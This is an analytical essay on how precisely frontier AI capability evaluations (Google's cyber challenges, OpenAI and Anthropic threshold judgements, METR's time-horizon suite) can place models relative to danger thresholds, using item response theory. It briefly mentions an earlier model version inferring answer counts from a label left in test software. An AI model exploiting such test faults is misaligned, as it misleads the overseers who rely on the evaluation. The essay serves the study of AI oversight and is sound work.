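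Google had expected the set to become too easy, so it had developed harder challenges with the same outside partner. Each one simulates a complete attack, in which the model might have to gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. Google took this to confirm that the model was still below the critical level.

Together, the two results place the model in a wide interval. A model with a true pass rate below 66% on the first set would solve 11 or more of the 12 tasks less than 5% of the time, and one with a true pass rate above 21% on the second set would fail all 13 less than 5% of the time. If all tasks within a set are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's ability is probably at least 0.7 logits above the difficulty of the first set and at least 1.3 logits below that of the second. The gap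 between the sets is then at least two logits, and the results put no upper limit on it.

If the gap is five logits and the threshold lies in the middle, the 25 tasks would give an information of 1.8 at the threshold and a standard error of 0.76 logits. Placing all 25 at the threshold would reduce the error to 0.40. With a discrimination of 2, the standard error would be 1.23 logits with the gap and 0.20 with all the tasks at the threshold.

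Whether the threshold lies in the gap depends on how one reads Google's definition. A model reaches the critical level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. It does not have to carry out a complete attack. Google expects AI to make attacks cheaper by fully or partly automating key skills. A model that handles most stages but never completes an attack could therefore provide a lot of help and still score zero on the second set.

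A score of zero could easily hide progress of this kind. Suppose each new challenge has four stages and the model has an even chance of ever getting past each one. It would complete about 6% of the challenges and would fail all 13 about 43% of the time. Recording the furthest stage reached would fill part of the gap without any new challenges. ExploitBench already gives credit for intermediate steps, using 16 "capability flags" for each vulnerability that range from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands.

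### Scores near 0% and 100%

A score of zero can show that a model is below a threshold if a model at the threshold would solve many of the tasks. If such a model would solve half of them, its chance of failing all 13 of Google's new challenges is 1 in 8,192. If it would solve only a tenth, the chance is about 1 in 4, so a score of zero is weak evidence.

The same reasoning applies to a perfect score. Astra received full credit for all 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. If a model at the threshold would fully exploit only half of them, a perfect score would leave no real doubt that Astra was above the threshold. But if a model at the threshold would exploit 98%, it would get a perfect score 44% of the time. ExploitBench is probably closer to the second case, because it supplies known flaws and their patches, whereas the Critical level requires a model to find unknown flaws. Astra's perfect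 score therefore could not show that it was above the level, although a low score would have been good evidence that it was below.

Google uses AI research tasks in this one-sided way. RE-Bench contains seven machine-learning tasks that each take a person several hours, and Google DeepMind ran the five that do not require internet access. To reach the critical level for automation, a model must be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Google argues that a model with low scores on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress substantially. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold. A high score would not have shown whether the model had reached the critical level, because research involves much more than five tasks of a few hours each.

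Google also gives 95% confidence intervals for RE-Bench, but it calculates them by resampling 24 runs of each task, so they leave out error from the choice of tasks.

Extreme scores may also come from faults in a test. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test on which Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each question offered five candidate molecules, only one of which would bind to the target, but the testers did not tell the model how many to choose. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred the right number from a label left in the software. Picking one molecule at random would succeed 20% of the time, so Astra's score of 0% probably reflects how it approached the question more than what it knew about proteins.

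At the other end, a test's practical ceiling may be well below 100%. The original grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in web-browser components, could not always identify the cause of a flaw correctly, which limited even a perfect solver's score. OpenAI replaced part of the grading and also dropped an AI research test with some problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. A developer who counted these unreachable points as the model's failures would underestimate the model.

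Saturation matters less at a threshold that models passed long ago. OpenAI used its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench to assess the High level in cybersecurity, but has retired both because newer models solve nearly everything in them. It no longer needs precision at that level for its strongest models, though it might for a smaller one.

### Reading a level off the success curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a way to turn scattered results into a single capability level. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot each group's success rate against its difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls over a middle range of difficulty and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

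For example, suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 90%, 45%, 15% and 0% of attempts at five levels of increasing difficulty. Its curve crosses 10% a third of the way from level 4 to level 5, so its capability level is about 4.3. A separate threat analysis determines which level is dangerous. Irregular notes that a threat may require several skills at once, so a model may need to reach a minimum level in each.

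In item response theory, a model's ability is instead the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. With a discrimination of 1, the difficulty at which it succeeds 10% of the time is 2.2 logits higher. The lower success rate makes sense for security, since an attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, someone with a 10% chance on each has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

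This caution reduces precision somewhat. Again with a discrimination of 1, a task that a model passes 10% of the time gives an information of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one that it passes half the time. Locating the 10% point as precisely as the 50% point therefore takes about 2.8 times as many tasks. The method also needs closely spaced levels. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate dropped from 92% on Google's first hard set to zero on the second, so its 10% point could be almost anywhere between them.

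The definition of success also affects the result. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's suites, Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack tasks at least once, but its average success rate over repeated attempts was 59%. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model has an even chance of solving a task if it succeeds on 6.7% of attempts and gets 10 independent attempts, or on 0.35% and gets 200. If the tasks have a discrimination of 1, allowing 10 or 200 attempts makes them 2.6 or 5.7 logits easier than scoring a single attempt. Changing the number of attempts may therefore move tasks further from the threshold than rewriting them would.

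### How much the scores count

None of the three companies lets a suite score settle a threshold decision automatically. At Google, cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model may have reached the critical level. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and if it cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, it applies protections as though the model had. It treated an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, this way in biology until further analysis convinced the company that the model was below the level.

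In biology, Google treats multiple-choice questions as a high-level signal, because they test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient to cause harm. It combines them with open-ended questions, expert attempts to extract dangerous help, outside testing and uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial in which novices used AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. That trial addressed the harm more directly than any question set, but it tested an older model.

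OpenAI gave more weight to its biology scores. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. The company says further laboratory trials could change this conclusion. It also considers two of those three tests close to saturation and may retire them.

In cybersecurity, the expert tests on a hardened browser and operating system were stronger evidence than the suites could provide. OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

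Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but it tested under different conditions from OpenAI. OpenAI's experts used the highest reasoning setting, internet access and up to 64 copies of the model working together, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The targets also differed, and the two may have used "hardened" differently. OpenAI treats all its evaluations as lower limits on what a model can do, so a success in one setting outweighs failures in another.

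Anthropic's recent verdicts also rely on broad judgement. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 level, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Suite scores still contribute to these verdicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes SecureBio's virology test among its CB-1 evaluations, and Google and OpenAI use the same test.

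Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold because the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. No set of short tasks directly measures whether a model can do that. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader policy change in February 2026, when Anthropic moved from determining whether models had crossed capability thresholds to assessing overall risk.

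Google has moved in a similar direction for AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a "holistic assessment", which found that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved, but is not significantly accelerating the research from end to end.

Google has also added lower thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate protections before a model reaches the critical level.

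### The missing information curves

Nobody can draw an information curve for these suites from published results. That would require the difficulty and discrimination of every task, and the threshold's position on the same scale. Companies mostly publish totals for a few models and broad labels such as "hard" or "Elite".

FrontierCyber illustrates how much the missing discriminations matter. Suppose its seven Elite challenges lie exactly at the threshold and the other 219 are four logits easier. If every challenge had a discrimination of 1, the Elite ones would give a total information of 1.8 at the threshold and the easier ones 3.9. With a discrimination of 2, the Elite ones would give 7.0 and the easier ones only 0.3. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, or therefore whether the 219 easier challenges help much with the decision.

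For some suites, the curve would also have to account for tasks that are not independent, as in TroubleshootingBench. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, draws its 262 tasks from only 19 programs.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that three traits explained most of the differences between the language models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Like most of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, these eight mainly concern behaviour rather than dangerous capability.

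Companies could publish each model's result on every task under a code number, without revealing the tasks. Outside researchers could then estimate the difficulty of tasks that some models pass and others fail. For a set that every model fails, like Google's 13 new challenges at the time of Gemini 3 Pro, they could still estimate only a lower limit on difficulty. Such tasks could also be placed on a scale by how long humans take to complete them, and METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has built its suite around these times.

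## How precise is METR's time-horizon suite at different task lengths?

METR publishes its task lengths and the curve it fits to the results, which is enough for a rough information calculation. Its suite tests how well AI models do software work without help. The suite has no official cut score, but METR gives some priority to measurements used to assess risks from AI autonomy, and a cut could be stated as a task length.

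Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the measure that METR reports. It is how long humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon passes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

### The suite and its curve

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks. According to Barry's March research note for METR, 66 are very short tasks, 157 come from a larger set called HCAST, and 5 are the RE-Bench tasks. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It relies on estimates for the other tasks.

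Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This has the same form as the two-parameter logistic model, with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. However, METR takes difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the AI models' answers, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by task. An AI model with a steep slope passes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and fails nearly all longer ones, while one with a shallow slope has mixed results over a wide range of lengths.

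The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. To stop a large family from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### How steep is the slope?

METR also reports an 80% horizon, and the two horizons together reveal the slope. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, so β multiplied by ln(h₅₀/h₈₀) must equal ln 4. Therefore

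β = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀/h₈₀)

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3. Barry's note supplies those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.60 |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.87 in the table's units. With that slope, a model passes 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 88% of tasks a tenth as long.

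A wide spread of task lengths is less wasteful when the curve is this shallow. An attempt gives β²P(1 − P) of information about ln h. With a slope of 0.87, a task ten times shorter or longer than the horizon gives 42% as much information as one at the horizon. With a slope of 2, it would give only 4%.

The range from one second to 30 hours is 11.6 units wide on the natural-log scale. By the formula aW/4, a peaked test would be about 2.5 times as informative as an evenly spread one for a model in the middle of that range. The 228 tasks then measure such a model as well as about 90 tasks of exactly the right length would. With a slope of 2, they would match only about 39 such tasks. A steep slope would still be preferable, even though concentrating the tasks has less extra benefit when the slope is shallow.

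### Information at four horizons

The published task counts allow a rough calculation of precision at particular horizons. The calculation assumes that the 66 very short tasks take up to a minute, 31 take 8 to 30 hours, and the other 131 lie in between. It also assumes that the tasks within each group are evenly spaced on the log scale, that each provides one independent result, and that the slope is 0.87.

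| Horizon | Information, slope known | Information, slope estimated | Calculated 95% range | METR's 95% interval for a model near that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.3 | 17.1 | 2.5 to 6.4 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2 hours | 17.1 | 16.5 | 1.2 to 3.2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours (o3) |
| 12 hours | 13.2 | 9.1 | 6.3 to 23 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 30 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 | 11 to 79 hours | None |

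The suite is about equally precise at four minutes and at two hours, with a standard error of about 0.25 in ln h at both lengths. A model's horizon must differ from a cut by a factor of about 1.6 for us to be 97.7% sure which side the model is on.

Precision falls towards the top of the suite's range, and having to estimate the slope of the success curve makes the loss much larger. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, so an error in the slope barely moves the point where the curve crosses 50%. For a model with a 30-hour horizon, every task is shorter than the horizon. The estimated crossing point then depends on how quickly success declines across those tasks, and uncertainty about the slope removes more than half of the information about the horizon.

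METR computes its own intervals by resampling the task families, then the tasks, then the attempts. The calculation closely reproduces METR's interval for o3, but its intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too narrow. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and attributes its width to a nearly saturated benchmark. Part of the discrepancy comes from that model's shallower slope. With β at 0.60, the calculated interval widens to between 5 and 29 hours, and its lower limit nearly matches METR's. Its upper limit is still far too low, because the formula assumes symmetrical errors and the suite has no tasks long enough to rule out a very long horizon.

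If a developer set a capability threshold at a horizon of 24 hours, these results could not show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was above or below it, but they would leave little doubt that o3 was below it.

### Too few tasks near the frontier

Late in 2025, a critic pointed out that only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite took between one and four hours. Most of that year's leading models had horizons in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours. Its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. The critic also warned that HCAST's task topics are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without intending to affect METR's results.

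METR's staff accepted that the sample was small. One replied that high-quality tasks are expensive, and that METR had made about the fewest that would give acceptable error bars and had already spent more than $150,000 timing humans. Another replied that many other curves would produce the same exponential trend across models. Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the most important result was the growth rate over several years, not any particular model's horizon. Kwa did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

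The reply is convincing for the trend. Horizons grew from seconds to hours over the period, so a factor-of-two error in one of them hardly changes the growth rate. But the same error could change a threshold decision about a single model.

By the same kind of calculation as before, the 14 tasks supply roughly a quarter of the information about a model with a two-hour horizon, and shorter and longer tasks supply the rest. The evidence from those other tasks is only as good as the assumed curve relating success to the logarithm of human time. If success does not decline along that curve, results on ten-minute tasks may give a misleading impression of performance on two-hour ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis, found such a departure for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

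The critique also objected that the trend can be reproduced from each model's overall accuracy and one assumed slope for all models, without knowing which tasks each model passed. This is not a fault, because a count of correct answers loses no information about ability when all items discriminate equally. METR uses the same method to estimate horizons on benchmarks that publish only a total score.

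Time Horizon 1.1 was a partial remedy. It raised the number of tasks by 34%, from 170 to 228, but more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The next table gives METR's 95% intervals, in minutes, before and after the change.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.5 to 10.3 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 4.1 and 4.3 |
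| GPT-5 | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 | 11.5 and 4.3 |

Longer tasks could not make the estimate for GPT-4 more precise, and its interval did not narrow. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, narrowed by an amount that corresponds to about 2.8 times as much information, from only a third more tasks. METR also corrected or removed some old tasks, so the new long tasks may not account for all of the improvement. The estimate for GPT-5 became no more precise in relative terms, although its estimated horizon rose by 55% and so moved closer to the top of the suite.

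Soon the larger suite could not reliably measure the newest models either. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." If the 31 longest tasks are evenly spaced on the log scale, only about 15 of them take more than 16 hours. One of METR's researchers had already conceded to other critics that the suite could not accurately measure Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours.

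### How easy tasks move a distant estimate

Near the suite's upper limit, a model's estimated horizon depends even on its results on very short tasks. Barry changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours.

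This happens because a few surprising failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower. Under the logistic model, success on such tasks is almost certain, but language models occasionally fail them. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 3.9 if it gives 98%, so a shallower curve fits these failures better.

The two pairs of horizons imply a slope of 0.60 for the real data and at least 0.92 for the altered data. The two curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict success on a little over 60% of attempts. The steeper curve then falls to 50% at 9 hours and the shallower one at 12. If the suite had many tasks of 20, 50 or 100 hours, the model's failures on them would directly determine where its curve crosses 50%. Barry found no substantial drop in horizon for any other model, and suggests that this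 one was affected because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

METR had made an error with a similar effect. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but changed those of older models less.

Barry also tried other curves. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another approached 0% and 100% much more slowly. Others replaced the logistic shape with local averages of the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent models.

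To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model, which corresponds to the Rasch model, gave the best predictions. With this curve, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours. At the edge of a suite, a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it removes. In the earlier calculation for a 12-hour horizon, knowing the slope raised the information from 9.1 to 13.2, which also illustrates the benefit of a shared slope.

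The choice of tasks mattered even more for this model. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models change by 5% to 10%. RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on the public tasks. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of attempts at one and all attempts at the other three.

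Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the model is good at the kind of optimization problem in RE-Bench. A handful of tasks near a model's level can therefore move its horizon by several hours, and no one can say that leaving them out would be wrong. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and the choice of curve less important.

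METR computes its intervals by resampling the tasks, so they account for the selection of tasks but not for the choice of curve or for error in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the error in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

Kwa notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than estimates of a single model's horizon, because a task that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for others. This would help with a threshold such as "twice the horizon of last year's model", but not with one set in hours.

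### More runs or more tasks?

METR has 1,368 results for each model, from six attempts at each of 228 tasks. These contain much less information than 1,368 results on different tasks would. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. It always passed about a third of them, never passed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on each of those remaining tasks. Two-thirds of the variance in a single result then comes from which task the model received, and one-third from luck on that attempt. Attempting each task six times removes most of the variance from luck but none of the variance between tasks. The variance of the average score falls by 28%, as much as it would with 38% more tasks. Even unlimited attempts would help only as much as adding 50% more tasks. With this mixture, an analyst who treated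 all six attempts at each task as independent would calculate a standard error about half its true size, a mistake that METR's resampling avoids.

The example also helps explain why the slopes are so shallow. GPT-5's chance of success on most individual tasks was close to 0% or 100%, so the curve for any one task is probably much steeper than METR's fitted curve. The fitted curve is shallow because tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A better measure of difficulty for AI would give steeper slopes, which would increase the benefit of placing tasks close to a threshold.

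Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a model is unreliable on particular tasks or unable to do them. They also reveal occasional successes, which matter if an attacker can keep trying.

### Success rates far from 50%

People who want to delegate work to a model might prefer a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR's whole suite contains. A model that fails 1% of tasks would pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 straight successes are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 tasks, a model that fails 5% of tasks would still pass them all about one time in five. Repeating the same 30 tasks would not help if the model fails on kinds of tasks that the suite lacks.

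The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The 99% horizon read off the fitted curve is unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is about 20 seconds on the curve fitted to the real data and about four minutes on the curve fitted to Barry's altered data. The 50% horizons from the two curves differ by only a third.

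Security assessments often concern the low-success end of the curve. Irregular's example of a capability level was the difficulty at which a model succeeds 10% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two curves put that point at about 480 hours and just under 100 hours. Both are far beyond the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1, so a suite that measures a 50% horizon tolerably well may provide almost no information about a threshold set at a low success rate.

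### The longer suite of November 2026

METR extended its suite in November. The added tasks would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

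The earlier calculation suggests how much adding longer tasks can improve precision. If METR had kept all 228 old tasks and added 54 lasting between 30 and 300 hours, spaced as closely as the old long ones, the suite would have 24% more tasks. For a model with a 30-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, the information would quadruple, from 4.1 to 16.5, and the standard error of ln h would fall from 0.49 to 0.25. Most of the gain comes from having tasks on both sides of the horizon, so that the estimate no longer depends on using the slope to extrapolate beyond the data.

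The main obstacle is cost, because those 54 tasks would average about 117 hours each, and having two people complete every one would take more than 12,000 hours of skilled work. The tasks are also hard to design, because long real-life projects usually involve other people and changing instructions, which a self-contained, automatically scored task leaves out.

METR also added more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These tasks test a part of research that the checkable tasks miss, so a model could have a long horizon on the checkable tasks and still do badly here. As with Google's 13 cyber challenges, though, an evaluation-design task that every model fails cannot show how close any of them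 is to passing.

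## Can task difficulty be estimated near a threshold that few models have reached?

A designer must know how hard tasks are before placing them at a threshold. Exam boards estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of a sample of test-takers, a process called calibration. Calibration cannot produce a finite difficulty estimate for a task that every model has failed, because a higher assumed difficulty always fits the failures better.

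Ability and difficulty enter the two-parameter model only through their difference, so the same formula, a²P(1 − P), gives both the information an item provides about a test-taker's ability and the information a test-taker provides about the item's difficulty. Suppose 20 models, with abilities spread evenly over six logits, each make one attempt at a task with a discrimination of 1.

| Difficulty of the task | Standard error of the difficulty (logits) | Chance that all 20 models fail |
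|---|---|---|
| Middle of the models' range | 0.58 | Almost zero |
| Top of the range | 0.78 | 7% |
| 2 logits above the top | 1.6 | 65% |
| 4 logits above the top | 4.1 | 94% |

Real errors would be larger, because these figures are calculated as if the models' abilities and the task's discrimination were known. If all 20 models fail, the task is probably at least about as hard as the top of their ability range, since all 20 would fail an appreciably easier task less than 5% of the time, but the failures don't put an upper limit on its difficulty.

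Testing more models of the same kind would improve the difficulty estimates only slowly. For the task two logits above the range, one new model at the task's level gives about as much information as 13 of the old ones. But if the task lies at the threshold, such a model has also reached the threshold, so the best data for estimating task difficulty arrive when the decision is already due.

Software may still return a finite difficulty for such a task, because analysts often add limits or prior assumptions to keep the estimates stable. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, kept every difficulty between −2 and 2 when they analysed 114 models on 20,986 items. They also dropped 1,685 items, or 8%, because every generative model gave the same answer, which in most cases was the right one. An estimate at the upper limit shows only that the item is hard.

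A task that every model fails may also be broken. Land and Bikel used a statistical model with an extra parameter, the chance that an arbitrarily strong AI model gives the expected answer. A low value can mean that the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the item is too hard for even the best models. To find wrong keys, they looked for items on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do. Of the 200 items this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, according to labels that another AI model compiled from several models' opinions. The method relies on differences between models, so it can't help when all of them fail alike. In that case, a person completing the task under the same conditions is better evidence that it is solvable.

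### Too few test-takers

Even when some models pass a task and others fail, the sample of models is usually small. Data sets in educational testing tend to have thousands of test-takers, and Cook and Hambleton considered 50 far too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models, and Nguyen and Fithian had 26 for their reanalysis of METR's suite.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the usual tools cope. They took realistic item properties and distributions of ability from six language-model benchmarks and simulated results under three item response models, in 18,000 conditions. They then compared four ways of recovering the true values:

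- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that make the results most probable, averaged over an assumed distribution of ability.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network, an approach that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposed, processes models and items in parallel branches.

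Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators sometimes gave unreliable estimates of item properties and unreliable model rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

When few models have reached a threshold, the calibration set may contain many weak models and a few strong ones, with a gap between them. Only the strong models' results then provide much information about the difficulty of the hardest tasks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, has already used variational inference to fit a statistical model in which difficulty is the only property of each item.

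There is also less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, because models from one family share much of their training and tend to fail the same items. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had results with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

Repeated runs can give a good estimate of each model's pass rate, but they cannot make up for missing models because they do not extend the range of ability in the sample. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave six benchmarks to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and collected 20 answers from each model to each question. When they fitted a curve that could not fall from the weakest model to the strongest, 62% of the items on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, showed no improvement.

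### Why selected items look better than they are

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. If every model above some level passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimated discrimination is infinite. This can easily happen by chance in a small sample. For example, if four models have abilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a task has a difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 1, the results will split this way about 84% of the time.

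Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of an item's high discrimination remains when it is estimated again on different AI models. They randomly split their AI models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, checked the same items in the second, and repeated this over ten random splits. The table shows the average share of the original discrimination that remained, for two benchmarks that test whether AI models refuse harmful requests.

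| Benchmark | Ordinary fit | Fit with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The loss comes from selecting items by their estimated discrimination. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the items with the highest estimates tend to have positive errors. Suppose 100 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. The 25 items with the highest estimates will have an average estimate of about 1.38. If their difficulties are all at the cut score, a designer who uses these estimates will calculate a standard error of ability of 0.29 logits. The true standard error is 0.40, the same as for any other 25 of these items at the cut.

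Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance, and it also affects human tests. An exam board that builds a test from the items estimated to be most informative will report more precision than the test has. The problem is smaller with thousands of candidates, because the estimates have smaller errors. It grows with the size of the item pool, because a larger pool contains more items that seem highly informative by chance. AI benchmarks often combine a large pool of items with a small set of models.

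The second column of the table shows the effect of regularization, here meaning prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one prior on each item's discrimination and another on its intercept, which combines difficulty and discrimination. The estimates for most items hardly changed.

Even the regularized figures contain a noticeable error. For items at the cut, the standard error of ability is inversely proportional to discrimination. If the second half's estimates are about right, the ordinary fit would make a test of the selected AdvBench items look about 3.6 times as precise as it is. With priors, the factor falls to about 1.5 for AdvBench and about 1.3 for HarmBench. A developer who used priors and calculated a standard error of 0.30 logits would actually have one of 0.40 to 0.44.

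### Human working time as a substitute

When designers can't estimate a task's difficulty from models' results, they can instead use the time people take to complete it, as METR does. However, people's times are noisy, and a task that takes people longer is not always harder for AI.

Barry's METR research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses tasks that several people completed to estimate the noise in task timings. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful timings narrows this range to a factor of about 1.6. Of the expert estimates that METR uses for the other tasks, 80% fall within a factor of four. But Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid timings, and Cotra notes that the long tasks more often have guessed times. The difficulty estimates are therefore least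 certain at the long end of the scale, where the newest models are.

HCAST is the largest part of METR's task suite. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Random errors of this size only moderately weaken a test aimed at a threshold. Suppose a designer chooses tasks that experts estimate to be exactly the threshold length, and success falls with the natural logarithm of the true length at a slope of 1. The true lengths will scatter around the threshold, and the test will lose about 19% of its information at the threshold. With a slope of 2, it will lose about 41%. Independent errors also partly cancel, so over 40 tasks they would typically shift the average length by a factor of only about 1.2.

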